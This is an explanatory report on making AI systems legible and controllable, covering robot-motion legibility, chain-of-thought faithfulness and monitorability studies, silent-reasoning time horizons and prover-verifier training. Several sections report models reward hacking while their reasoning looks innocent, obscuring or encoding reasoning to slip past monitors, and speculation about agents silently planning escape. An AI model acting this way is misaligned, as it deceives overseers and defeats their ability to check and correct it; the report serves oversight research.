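# Designing AI systems that people can understand and control

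## What does it mean for an AI system to be legible and controllable?

The legibility of an AI system is how easily a person, or a weaker system standing in for one, can follow and check what it says or does. Its controllability is how reliably a person can direct, correct, stop or reverse what it does. Both became harder to achieve once people stopped writing AI systems line by line. A language model's rules come from training rather than from a programmer, and the people who trained it cannot simply read them off.

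To oversee an AI system, people need evidence of what it is doing. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on 25 expert interviews and identifies four things overseers can examine: a model's internal activations (the numbers that pass through it as it computes), its written reasoning, its actions in the outside world, and the messages that AI systems send one another. AISI judged that current oversight techniques largely work but rely on features of today's systems, such as reasoning in text, that may not last.

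### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these strengths, called weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant.

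Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers may first train it further on chosen examples. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a reward or a penalty, and the algorithm makes the rewarded kind more likely. The reward can come from human preferences between answers or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check, such as whether the answer is right or the code runs correctly. Outcome-based training is reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result, without grading the reasoning that led to it for readability or anything else.

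Many models now write at length before they answer. This text is the chain of thought, or written reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer point by point. A model with one went through the clues, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. The extra text costs computing power and improves the answer. It also gives an overseer something to read, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. (The sugar-cube answer was legible too, in its way. Anyone can see that a sugar cube is white, and so can reject it.)

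An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory store or the controls of a computer, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. The software that connects the model to its tools is called scaffolding. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. Much of what people can see and control is in the system around the model.

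### Properties that come apart

Researchers need several terms to describe an AI system's transparency, because a system can have one kind without another.

Legibility is different from faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes scoring the legibility of written reasoning from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), using a language model as the grader and human ratings to calibrate it. This score measures only readability. Suppose a prompt hints that the answer is B, and the model picks B because of the hint but writes a tidy derivation that never mentions it. That reasoning could score a 4 despite being unfaithful. Reasoning can also be faithful but illegible, as when a model really does work through a problem in its text but uses a private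 shorthand that no reader can follow.

Davies and Bearman list three ways for a chain of thought to be unfaithful, and each needs its own test:

- The model may settle the answer first and rationalise it afterwards. Testers plant a cue that demonstrably sways the answer and look for any mention of it.
- The model may need the extra computation that writing gives it, while the words themselves do not reflect that computation. Here testers alter the text and see whether performance drops as it should.
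- The text may hide content in its exact wording (steganography). A paraphrase that keeps the apparent meaning should then damage the answer.

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a system's reasoning, actions and outputs whether it is working as intended. It is easy to confuse with faithfulness because researchers estimate both from behaviour, but *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures them differently. To measure faithfulness, a predictor sees a model's answer and reasoning on one question and guesses its answer to a slightly altered question. The score reflects how much the reasoning improves the guess. To measure monitorability, the experimenters intervene to change the model's answer, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning has to detect the influence.

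A monitor can misjudge a system's reasoning even when that reasoning is readable. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models analyse code for security flaws, then asked a jury of three language models to grade the analyses. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. On the smallest model's analyses, it matched the human labels 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across all three models, it marked as incorrect only 4 of the 34 analyses that people had judged incorrect. In one that it missed, the model claimed that stray null characters would make a program overflow its memory. The jury accepted this, although the functions in question all stop at the same null character, so no overflow occurs. A human expert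 given the same materials agreed moderately well with the original labels. The jurors were not the strongest models available at the time, so the result may not hold for a better jury.

Interpretability is the extent to which people can describe a model's internal computation in terms they understand. A monitor can evidently succeed even when interpretation fails, as in another study by Li and colleagues. They gave models factual questions with and without a hint that appealed to an authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers the hint had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitoring result is weaker than it looks, because the test set was small and a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. The failed search also does not prove that no compact mechanism exists.

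*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes controllability as a person's capacity to direct, oversee, intervene in and override AI actions. Under *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The ISO technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) also covers handing over control and the resources this takes. Stopping a system is the crudest of these powers, and *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues for interventions that redirect a process and let it resume. It also argues that interventions should be rare enough that users don't have to watch in detail all the time.

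People can control things they do not understand. Most people couldn't explain why a spam filter caught a particular message, but they can still retrieve the message or turn the filter off. A system can also be legible without being controllable. For example, an agent might write in plain English that it is about to delete a folder, then delete it two seconds later, before anyone has read the line. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that an overseer needs authority, skill, willingness and a correct grasp of the situation, as well as an intervention that is available and workable at that moment.

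Understanding a system still helps people control it a great deal. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) defines a model as intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change in an input feature will change the output, and can reliably modify that response. Its example is a model that estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of dying by adding up separate terms for age, asthma and other features. The asthma term wrongly lowered the estimated risk, probably because asthma patients had received prompt and aggressive treatment. Because the term was separate, an expert could see the error and set the term to zero. Large neural networks have no such ready-made list of terms, but researchers who locate a meaningful feature inside one can try steering, which means directly raising or lowering that feature to change the model's behaviour without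 retraining.

AI developers also report "chain-of-thought controllability", a confusing term for a model's ability to reshape or obscure its own reasoning when it is under observation. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI found this ability substantially higher in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, than in earlier models. More controllability in this sense gives people less assurance, even if the model never uses the ability to hide anything.

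### The definition from robotics

Robotics has an exact definition of legibility that applies to behavior, so it can be used even when a system produces no text. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) begins with two inferences that people make about one another. Someone who sees a person pour coffee beans into a grinder infers that the goal is coffee. Someone who already knows that the person wants coffee expects the beans to go into the grinder. Motion is legible when it helps an observer infer the goal from the action, and predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. Experiments in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) confirmed that legibility and predictability can contradict each other.

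The legibility of a movement is the probability that an observer gives to the true goal after seeing only the beginning:

legibility = P(goal | part of the movement seen so far)

Bayes' rule shows where this probability comes from:

P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | goal) × P(goal)

The last factor is the prior, or how likely each goal seemed before the robot moved. The other is the likelihood, or how probable this beginning would be if the robot were heading for that goal. To estimate the likelihood, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect efficiency. Give every path a cost C, for instance its length, and let its probability be proportional to exp(−C), so that detours remain possible but quickly become improbable. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, write the resulting likelihood in a compact form:

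P(movement so far | goal) = exp(−cost so far − cost from here to the goal) / exp(−cost of going to the goal directly)

A beginning is therefore likely under a goal if it adds little to the cost of getting there.

Now put two cups on a table and let the robot reach for the one on the right. The observer has no idea which cup it will be, so each prior is 0.5. The likelihoods here are invented for illustration. If the hand goes straight for the right cup, its early path looks much like the start of a reach for the left one, so let the likelihood be 0.5 under the right cup and 0.4 under the left:

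belief in the right cup = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.25 / 0.45 ≈ 0.56

The observer is hardly better off than with a coin toss. Let the hand instead swing out to the right before it closes in, with likelihoods of 0.3 and 0.05:

belief in the right cup = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.175 ≈ 0.86

The curved start is less likely than the direct one under both cups, but it is more informative because it is much less likely under the wrong cup than under the right one. The ratio of the two likelihoods rises from 1.25 to 6, and with equal priors, only that ratio affects which cup an observer should expect. Performance given up to make a system's output or workings easier to follow is called a legibility tax, which here is the extra length of the curved path.

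Exaggerating a robot's movement makes its intent clearer only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa used an algorithm to bend a robot's path so that its intent would be easier to read, and tested the results on novices. Legibility increased significantly when the path stayed within a set bound on how surprising it could be. Beyond that bound, the movement confused people and they became less confident about what the robot intended.

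Faria and colleagues extend legibility from single movements to sequences of decisions with uncertain outcomes. They replace the usual reward with one modelled on the legibility score, so that the agent prefers actions that distinguish its real goal from the alternatives. In principle, this works for software agents as well as robots. However, it assumes that the observer has a list of possible goals to choose from and that the designer knows what the observer regards as efficient. The first assumption is easy to meet with two cups but hard to meet with an agent that has a web browser and an open-ended task. The method can also be used to deceive. If the robot is reaching for the right cup and the designer enters the left cup as the goal to convey, the same procedure finds the movement that best misleads the observer.

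### Legible to whom

The probability in the robotics definition is an observer's estimate, so it can vary from one observer to another. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa objected that earlier methods assumed an observer who sees everything, when real people watch from a particular spot. Faria and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot served water to groups of three. Some movements designed to be legible misled people because, from their position, the arm seemed to be heading for somebody else. The remedy was to plan each movement for all three viewpoints.

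People want to know different things about the same software. *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks* (Zhou and Danks, 2020) uses a face recognition system as an example. A person whom the system has identified, perhaps wrongly, needs to know what would have changed the result, such as the lighting, the angle or some feature of the face. A user needs to know what the identification means and when it is reliable, but can ignore the algorithm. Only the engineers need a causal explanation that covers the architecture, training data and internal states, because only they have to repair the system.

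An auditor asks the same questions as an engineer but works outside the company, so the design problem is largely one of access. Li and colleagues distinguish four tiers: the internal computation, the raw chain of thought, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that appears on the user's screen. Information can be lost at every step. A summary may omit hesitation and backtracking that would have shown an auditor how shaky the reasoning was, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A summary that suits a user can therefore be nearly useless for an audit. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders the raw reasoning. Developers have reasons to hesitate, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Several developers have already shared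 raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, under agreed terms.

The reader of an AI system's work is often another model. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that AI companies, governments and third parties already use AI models as monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. These monitors can read far more than any human staff could, and a developer may choose a weaker model for the job because it is cheaper or easier to trust. The system then has to be legible to that model, and requiring more explicit evidence does not guarantee that it will be. When Li and colleagues required their jury to quote code to support every condition for a security flaw, the jury stopped accepting bad analyses but also rejected nearly all the good ones.

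### Three routes to legibility

Developers can try to make an AI system legible by training for legibility, selecting for it, or designing the interface around the system. The example of the robot and the two cups is enough to distinguish these approaches.

Training for legibility changes the robot's behavior. Its makers add a reward for movements that observers interpret correctly, and the arm learns to swing wide. For language models, one version pairs a prover, which produces solutions, with a verifier, a usually weaker model that judges whether they are correct. The aim is for the verifier to accept correct solutions (completeness) and reject incorrect ones (soundness). Other versions reward the model's written reasoning, or build the model with a concept layer, which routes its predictions through features labelled with human concepts. The danger is that a model may learn to look clear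 without being so, because the reward depends only on what the judge can see.

Selection does not change how a system is trained. A robot's makers generate ten movements, or build several robots, and keep the one that observers understand best. An AI developer can do the same with candidate answers, training runs or whole models. This does not directly push any one candidate to please the judge, though repeated selection can favour candidates that fool the judge. Selection also fails if none of the candidates is legible.

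An interface can show which cup a robot arm is about to reach for, without changing how the arm moves, by lighting a lamp beside that cup first. Comparable features in AI systems include previews, activity logs, undo commands and direct manipulation, an interface style in which users act on visible objects through quick, reversible steps. An interface may let users see how the system works, or let users or third parties alter or extend it, but it can do either without the other. Many agents also ask permission before they act. This lets users veto an action, but they may pay less attention when asked to approve many mostly harmless actions, a problem called approval fatigue.

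## Does ordinary training keep a model's reasoning readable?

Ordinary training does not reliably keep a model's reasoning readable, so developers may need to train for legibility. Most reasoning models still write in recognisable language, and their monitors depend on that. But the models learned to do this from human text during pretraining, and outcome-based training does little to maintain it. Since 2025, researchers have found models that write gibberish on the way to a correct answer, models that skip steps a weaker reader needs, and models whose reasoning is clear but has little to do with what they finally do. The newest models can also solve fairly hard problems without writing any reasoning.

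### What a reward for correct answers leaves out

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used a common form of reinforcement learning that makes the problem easy to see. The model attempts the same task eight times, and each attempt receives a reward. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the group:

advantage = reward of this attempt − average reward of the group

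Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets three attempts right, earning 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.375, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.375. The algorithm makes all the text in the correct attempts more likely and all the text in the wrong ones less likely.

Suppose one of the correct attempts sets out every step, another jumps from the second step to the ninth, and another uses abbreviations that no reader would recognise. All three have an advantage of 0.625, so the algorithm has no basis for reinforcing the clear one more than the others.

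Penalizing length can make a model's reasoning harder to read. Every token (a word or a piece of one) takes computing time, so developers have a reason to penalize long solutions. If a correct solution earns a reward of 1, minus 0.0001 per token, a correct solution of 5,000 tokens earns 0.5 and one of 1,000 tokens earns 0.9. The safest way for the model to shorten its text is to leave out whatever it can work out without writing. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) points out that a weaker reader may need those steps.

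A model can develop private shorthand even when training doesn't penalise length. If an odd phrase or a switch of language appears in correct attempts, the algorithm strengthens it, even if it didn't contribute to the answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that its model R1-Zero produced reasoning that mixed languages and was hard to read after training that rewarded only correct answers and a simple format. Some training methods penalise a model for drifting far from its starting point, which slows these changes but does not reward clarity.

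*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) looked for the same problem in 14 reasoning models, using an AI judge to find text that carried no meaning. Most of the models, with Anthropic's Claude as the exception, produced some illegible reasoning and then returned to a readable final answer. Their reasoning was less legible on harder questions. It is unclear how much the illegible passages helped the models answer. Accuracy fell by 53% when a model had to answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, which suggests that the rest mattered. But across repeated attempts at the same question, legibility did not correlate with success. One possible explanation is that cutting passages out of a chain of thought disrupts the model even if the missing words contributed little.

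Training can also make a model's final answers harder to follow. A 2024 OpenAI study of provers and verifiers found that training for correctness alone made solutions to school mathematics problems harder for people to check.

### How much of the reasoning a weaker model can use

A chain of thought can leave out half its steps even though every sentence is clear, and a judge that looks for gibberish will miss this. Roytburg and colleagues therefore measured how much one model's reasoning helps a weaker model solve the same problem. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces, or complete chains of thought, by having 12 open-weight models each attempt 7,033 problems. These were 5,000 competition mathematics problems (MATH), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic puzzles from the American law school admission test (LSAT).

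The researchers then gave two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, a problem and the beginning of a trace, and allowed them up to 1,024 tokens to finish the solution. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that all 12 larger models had solved. If the small models do well with only a short part of a trace, the model that wrote it has written down steps that they can build on.

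The resulting score is called first-order transfer utility (FOTU). For a reasoning model T, first take the small models' average accuracy after they have seen x percent of a trace:

μ_T(x) = (1/|S|) Σ_W (1/|P_x|) Σ_p f(W, p, x)

Here S is the set of small models, W is one of them, P_x is the set of problems with a score at that point, and f(W, p, x) is how often W solves problem p after seeing the first x percent of T's trace. Then average over all the cut-off points X, which run from 2% to 100% in steps of 2:

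FOTU(T) = (1/|X|) Σ_x μ_T(x)

In an invented example with four cut-off points, a trace that raises the small models' accuracy steadily, from 0.20 to 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95, scores 0.61. A trace that gives accuracies of 0.20, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.95 scores 0.41. Both traces lead to the same final accuracy, but the first gives a weak reader much more useful information before the end.

A model could score well on this measure just by stating the answer in its first line, so the researchers added a second-order score for how evenly the small models' first correct answers are spread along the trace. They also recalculated FOTU using only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared, and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same (average correlation of 0.84).

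The results for the 12 models, in order of accuracy, were as follows. A brevity rank of 1 means the shortest traces.

| Model | Accuracy | FOTU rank | Brevity rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
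| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most accurate of the twelve models but ranked eleventh for transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility (95% confidence interval −0.42 to −0.36). They conclude that current training produces reasoning that works for strong models but teaches weak ones little.

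The table supports a more modest conclusion. Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 was close behind it on both. The correlation between the two overall rankings is about −0.17, which is hard to tell from zero with 12 models. Transfer utility is more clearly related to trace length. The four models with the highest transfer utility are the four that write the longest traces, and the study reports a correlation of 0.68 between length and transfer. Length does not explain everything, since the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility hardly changed (−0.37) after the researchers controlled for length. Still, the data better fit the idea that concise reasoning leaves out what weak readers need than the idea that capable models must be hard to follow.

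Transfer utility matters for oversight only if it also predicts how well a weak model can catch mistakes. To test whether it does, the researchers asked small models to judge whether complete traces were correct. Some of the faulty traces contained an error that a larger model had planted and carried through to the conclusion, while others contained the reasoning model's own mistakes.

- On mathematics, higher transfer utility went with more trustworthy alarms. Its correlation with Phi-3-Mini's precision, the share of flagged traces that really were wrong, was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones.
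- On the law school puzzles with planted errors, precision again improved with transfer utility, but the share of errors caught did not.
- On graduate science, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. Small models often lack the facts they would need to check such reasoning, however clearly it is written.

Monitoring of GPT-OSS-120B's mathematics worked worst on the errors that mattered most, those the model made itself. It scored 0.47 on these errors and 0.83 on planted ones, on a scale that combines precision with the share of errors caught, where 1 is perfect. The scores for Kimi-K2-Thinking were 0.80 and 0.93.

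Developers also use reward models, which score outputs during training. Roytburg and colleagues tested whether three of them favour legible reasoning, using problems that every model had solved. The scores had almost no correlation with transfer utility, so training against these reward models would probably not improve it.

The study's biggest limitation is that it uses small models in place of people. A person may well give up on a 5,000-token trace that repeats itself and keeps changing direction, while a model with a billion weights will process all of it. Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces were the most useful to the small models but also the second most repetitive. The study also excluded the leading proprietary models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning, partly for commercial reasons.

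In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained smaller models on four kinds of text: DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning, summaries of it, explanations written after the fact, and verifiably correct traces generated by an algorithm. They also asked 100 people to rate how interpretable each kind was. The raw reasoning produced the best-performing models but got the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-R1 came third for transfer utility, so a trace can be among the most useful for a small model and still be unpleasant for a person to follow. Developers who want reasoning that people can check will have to test it on people.

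### Readable reasoning that does not explain the answer

Even a chain of thought that everyone can follow may be unfaithful. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) examines how outcome-based training affects two properties of a chain of thought.

They call the first causal importance, which is whether the model uses its reasoning to reach the answer. To measure it, they cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after k tokens of reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T of them. The score is the average difference between the two:

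causal importance = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and, with natural logarithms, at most about 0.69. If the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.85 near the start and 0.90 at the end, the early divergence is only about 0.003, because the answer was already nearly settled. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.90, the divergence is about 0.37.

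The second property is sufficiency, which means that the reasoning contains enough for someone else to reach the answer. The researchers deleted any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times. This test is lenient because reasoning can pass while missing some steps, so reasoning that fails is very vague.

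The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, meaning the model's answer was effectively fixed before it began to write. In a geometry task, training led the model to write out slopes, line equations and intersections, and both scores rose. In a matrix rearrangement task, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results.

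Yu and colleagues suspected that the model did not need written reasoning for many of the puzzles. They trained it again to answer directly, and on the tasks where both scores had ended up low, it did about as well as it had with reasoning, or better. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where training had improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Where the reasoning was sufficient before training, it tended to be sufficient afterwards too (a correlation of 0.62).

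Taken separately, each property held steady or improved on more than half of the tasks, so these results do not show a general collapse. The researchers also found that an extra reward could raise both scores without lowering accuracy. The main model was small, and puzzles that it can solve without written reasoning are poor tests of reasoning. Still, the experiment shows that a rise in accuracy is not evidence that the written reasoning produced it. The explanation also counts against the hope that stronger models will be more transparent, because a stronger model can solve more problems without written reasoning.

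Yan and Hewitt studied a different gap between reasoning and behaviour. Developers cannot write a perfect reward for every task, and a model can learn to collect an imperfect one while failing the real task, which is known as reward hacking. A person might expect the model's reasoning to give this away. To find out, the researchers wrote a true reward and a flawed reward for each of three tasks:

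- In a writing task, the prompt set a word limit. The true reward went to responses within the limit and the flawed one to responses that exceeded it.
- In a judging task, the model scored two responses that people had liked equally, one by Google's Gemini and one by Anthropic's Claude. The true reward favoured equal scores and the flawed one favoured Gemini.
- In a coding task, the true reward required a program to pass every test. The flawed one required it to pass at least one test and fail at least one.

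Researchers used three open-weight models. For each task, they trained one copy of a model on the true reward and another on the flawed reward. They then gave a monitor model the prompt, the task's purpose and the chain of thought, but not the final output.

The copies trained on flawed rewards hacked 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the others. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the writing task, models wrote up to three times the permitted length after reasoning mostly about how to stay within the limit. In the judging task, the monitor was almost useless, scoring no more than 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Coding results varied widely between training runs.

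Earlier research had shown that models may hide their intentions if developers penalise them for revealing bad ones. In this experiment, nobody had put any pressure on the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models had learned to discuss what was in the prompt, so the flawed reward, which was never there, changed their output without being mentioned in their reasoning. The flawed rewards were cruder than most that a developer would use by mistake, and anyone who counted the words would have caught the writing hack immediately. But the experiment is a good argument against relying on the chain of thought alone, since an overseer who read it would have found it sensible and seen no sign of bad behaviour.

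### Reasoning without text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) is the best-known case for monitoring written reasoning anyway. It argues that readable reasoning is a useful but fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its more than 40 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere, as Gil reported in *OpenAI, Google, and Meta Researchers Warn We May Lose the Ability*.

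Reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, is useful partly because of how language models compute. Nearly all of them are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. This limits how many steps, each depending on the last, a model can take before it has to write something. Once it has written an intermediate result, it can read the result back and continue from there. On a long enough problem, the model has to use its text as working memory, which an overseer can read. Serious sabotage would probably require planning long enough to need this memory. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found support for the argument in experiments where models struggled to evade monitors if the task was too hard to do without a chain of thought.

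Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they do not have to. This gives overseers some insight into how models reason on easier tasks, but further training could remove this tendency.

Korbak and colleagues gave several reasons why the chance to monitor models by reading their reasoning might not last. More outcome-based training could make that reasoning drift away from ordinary language. Developers who train the reasoning to look good might teach models to hide things. New architectures might feed a model's activations back into it directly, so that even long reasoning would never have to become text. They recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to deploy it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has made a similar recommendation.

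The argument from working memory depends on how hard a problem has to be before a model needs to write. Researchers can measure this by forbidding written reasoning and giving the model increasingly hard problems. AISI did so with mathematics as part of the testing behind Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI had tested could solve only problems estimated to take such a student at most about 6 minutes.

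A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, reached a similar figure but shows how uncertain such estimates are. It used 37 sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and puzzles, to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human time) at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, leaving too few hard tasks to show where it begins to fail. On the 31 sets that call for short answers, the plain calculation gave 2.5 hours, with no upper limit on the uncertainty. Adding ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, and assuming the model would fail them all, gave about 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets that were too easy gave 9 minutes. The analysts' best guess was 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 for GPT-5.5.

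One reader objected that nobody knows whether the model would fail the imaginary tasks, and preferred to say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The horizon also depends heavily on the choice of a 50% success rate. With the same imaginary tasks included, the horizon at 80% success was only about a minute and a half.

The scores on particular tasks are easier to interpret than the overall estimate. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 77% on a set of competition mathematics problems, up from 39% for GPT-5.5. It made no errors on chains of up to ten lookups, where each lookup depends on the previous answer. This is the kind of sequential work that Korbak and colleagues' argument concerns, though ten steps are within the theoretical limit because large models have many more than ten layers. But GPT-6 Astra solved only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles,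 which are also number grids.

When the analysts also added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition mathematics problem, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no reasoning, but they give the model more positions at which to compute, and an overseer reading the whole exchange could not tell from the numbers what the model computed there.

The change came sooner than these researchers had expected. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites their earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, that time horizons without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

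OpenAI's research suggests that the trend will continue. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without writing out their steps when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Separately, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each make a model better at controlling what appears in its reasoning. The researchers regard both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. If they are right, a developer could avoid every mistake in reinforcement learning and still lose some monitorability by building a better base model.

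Developers have already reported that some newer models are harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the GPT-6 Astra model card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than previous versions, according to 凤凰网科技.

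The release of GPT-6 Astra led to a public dispute between some of the 2025 paper's co-authors (TNW, 2026). The dispute came amid unconfirmed reports that OpenAI had deliberately made the model's reasoning less visible to improve its capabilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the co-authors, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

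It is harder to say how much an overseer loses when a model can do mathematics that would take a person 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning. A model that can reason silently does not necessarily use that ability to hide anything, and much of the work people give to agents would take a person many hours. Readers of the time-horizon analysis disagreed. One argued that even a few minutes of planning is enough to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help, and that an agent can plan this way repeatedly during a long task. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, provided that AI companies are competent, but was alarmed by the speed of the change. The measurements so far cover only single problems, so they do not show whether many short stretches of silent reasoning can add up to a long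 plan.

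## Can models be trained to give answers that people can check?

Developers can train a model to give answers that are easier to check, at least on problems where they already know the right answers. Such training becomes more valuable as models get better at reasoning without writing out their steps, because a person who can check every line of a solution does not need to know how the model found it. But the training has reduced accuracy, and later researchers have tried to recover the lost accuracy and to extend the training to problems with no answer key.

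The main experiment is OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It took a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021 for yes-or-no questions and applied it to school mathematics.

### The rules of the game

A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prompt assigns the prover one of two roles, helpful or sneaky. In both roles, the prover should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but they should be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role.

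The aim is a prover and verifier with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts all of its solutions.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

A verifier needs both properties, because it could accept every correct solution by accepting everything, or avoid every error by rejecting everything. Real models can only approximate the two properties, so the researchers looked for a high acceptance rate on correct solutions and a low one on the attacks they tried.

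Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, from 0 to 1, and let c be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is not. The verifier incurs a loss l(v, c), which is smallest when its score equals c. Its reward is

R_V = −½ E[l(v, c) for helpful solutions] − ½ E[l(v, c) for sneaky solutions]

where E is the average over problems. The prover's reward is

R_P = ½ E[r(v, c) for helpful solutions] + ½ E[r(v, 1 − c) for sneaky solutions]

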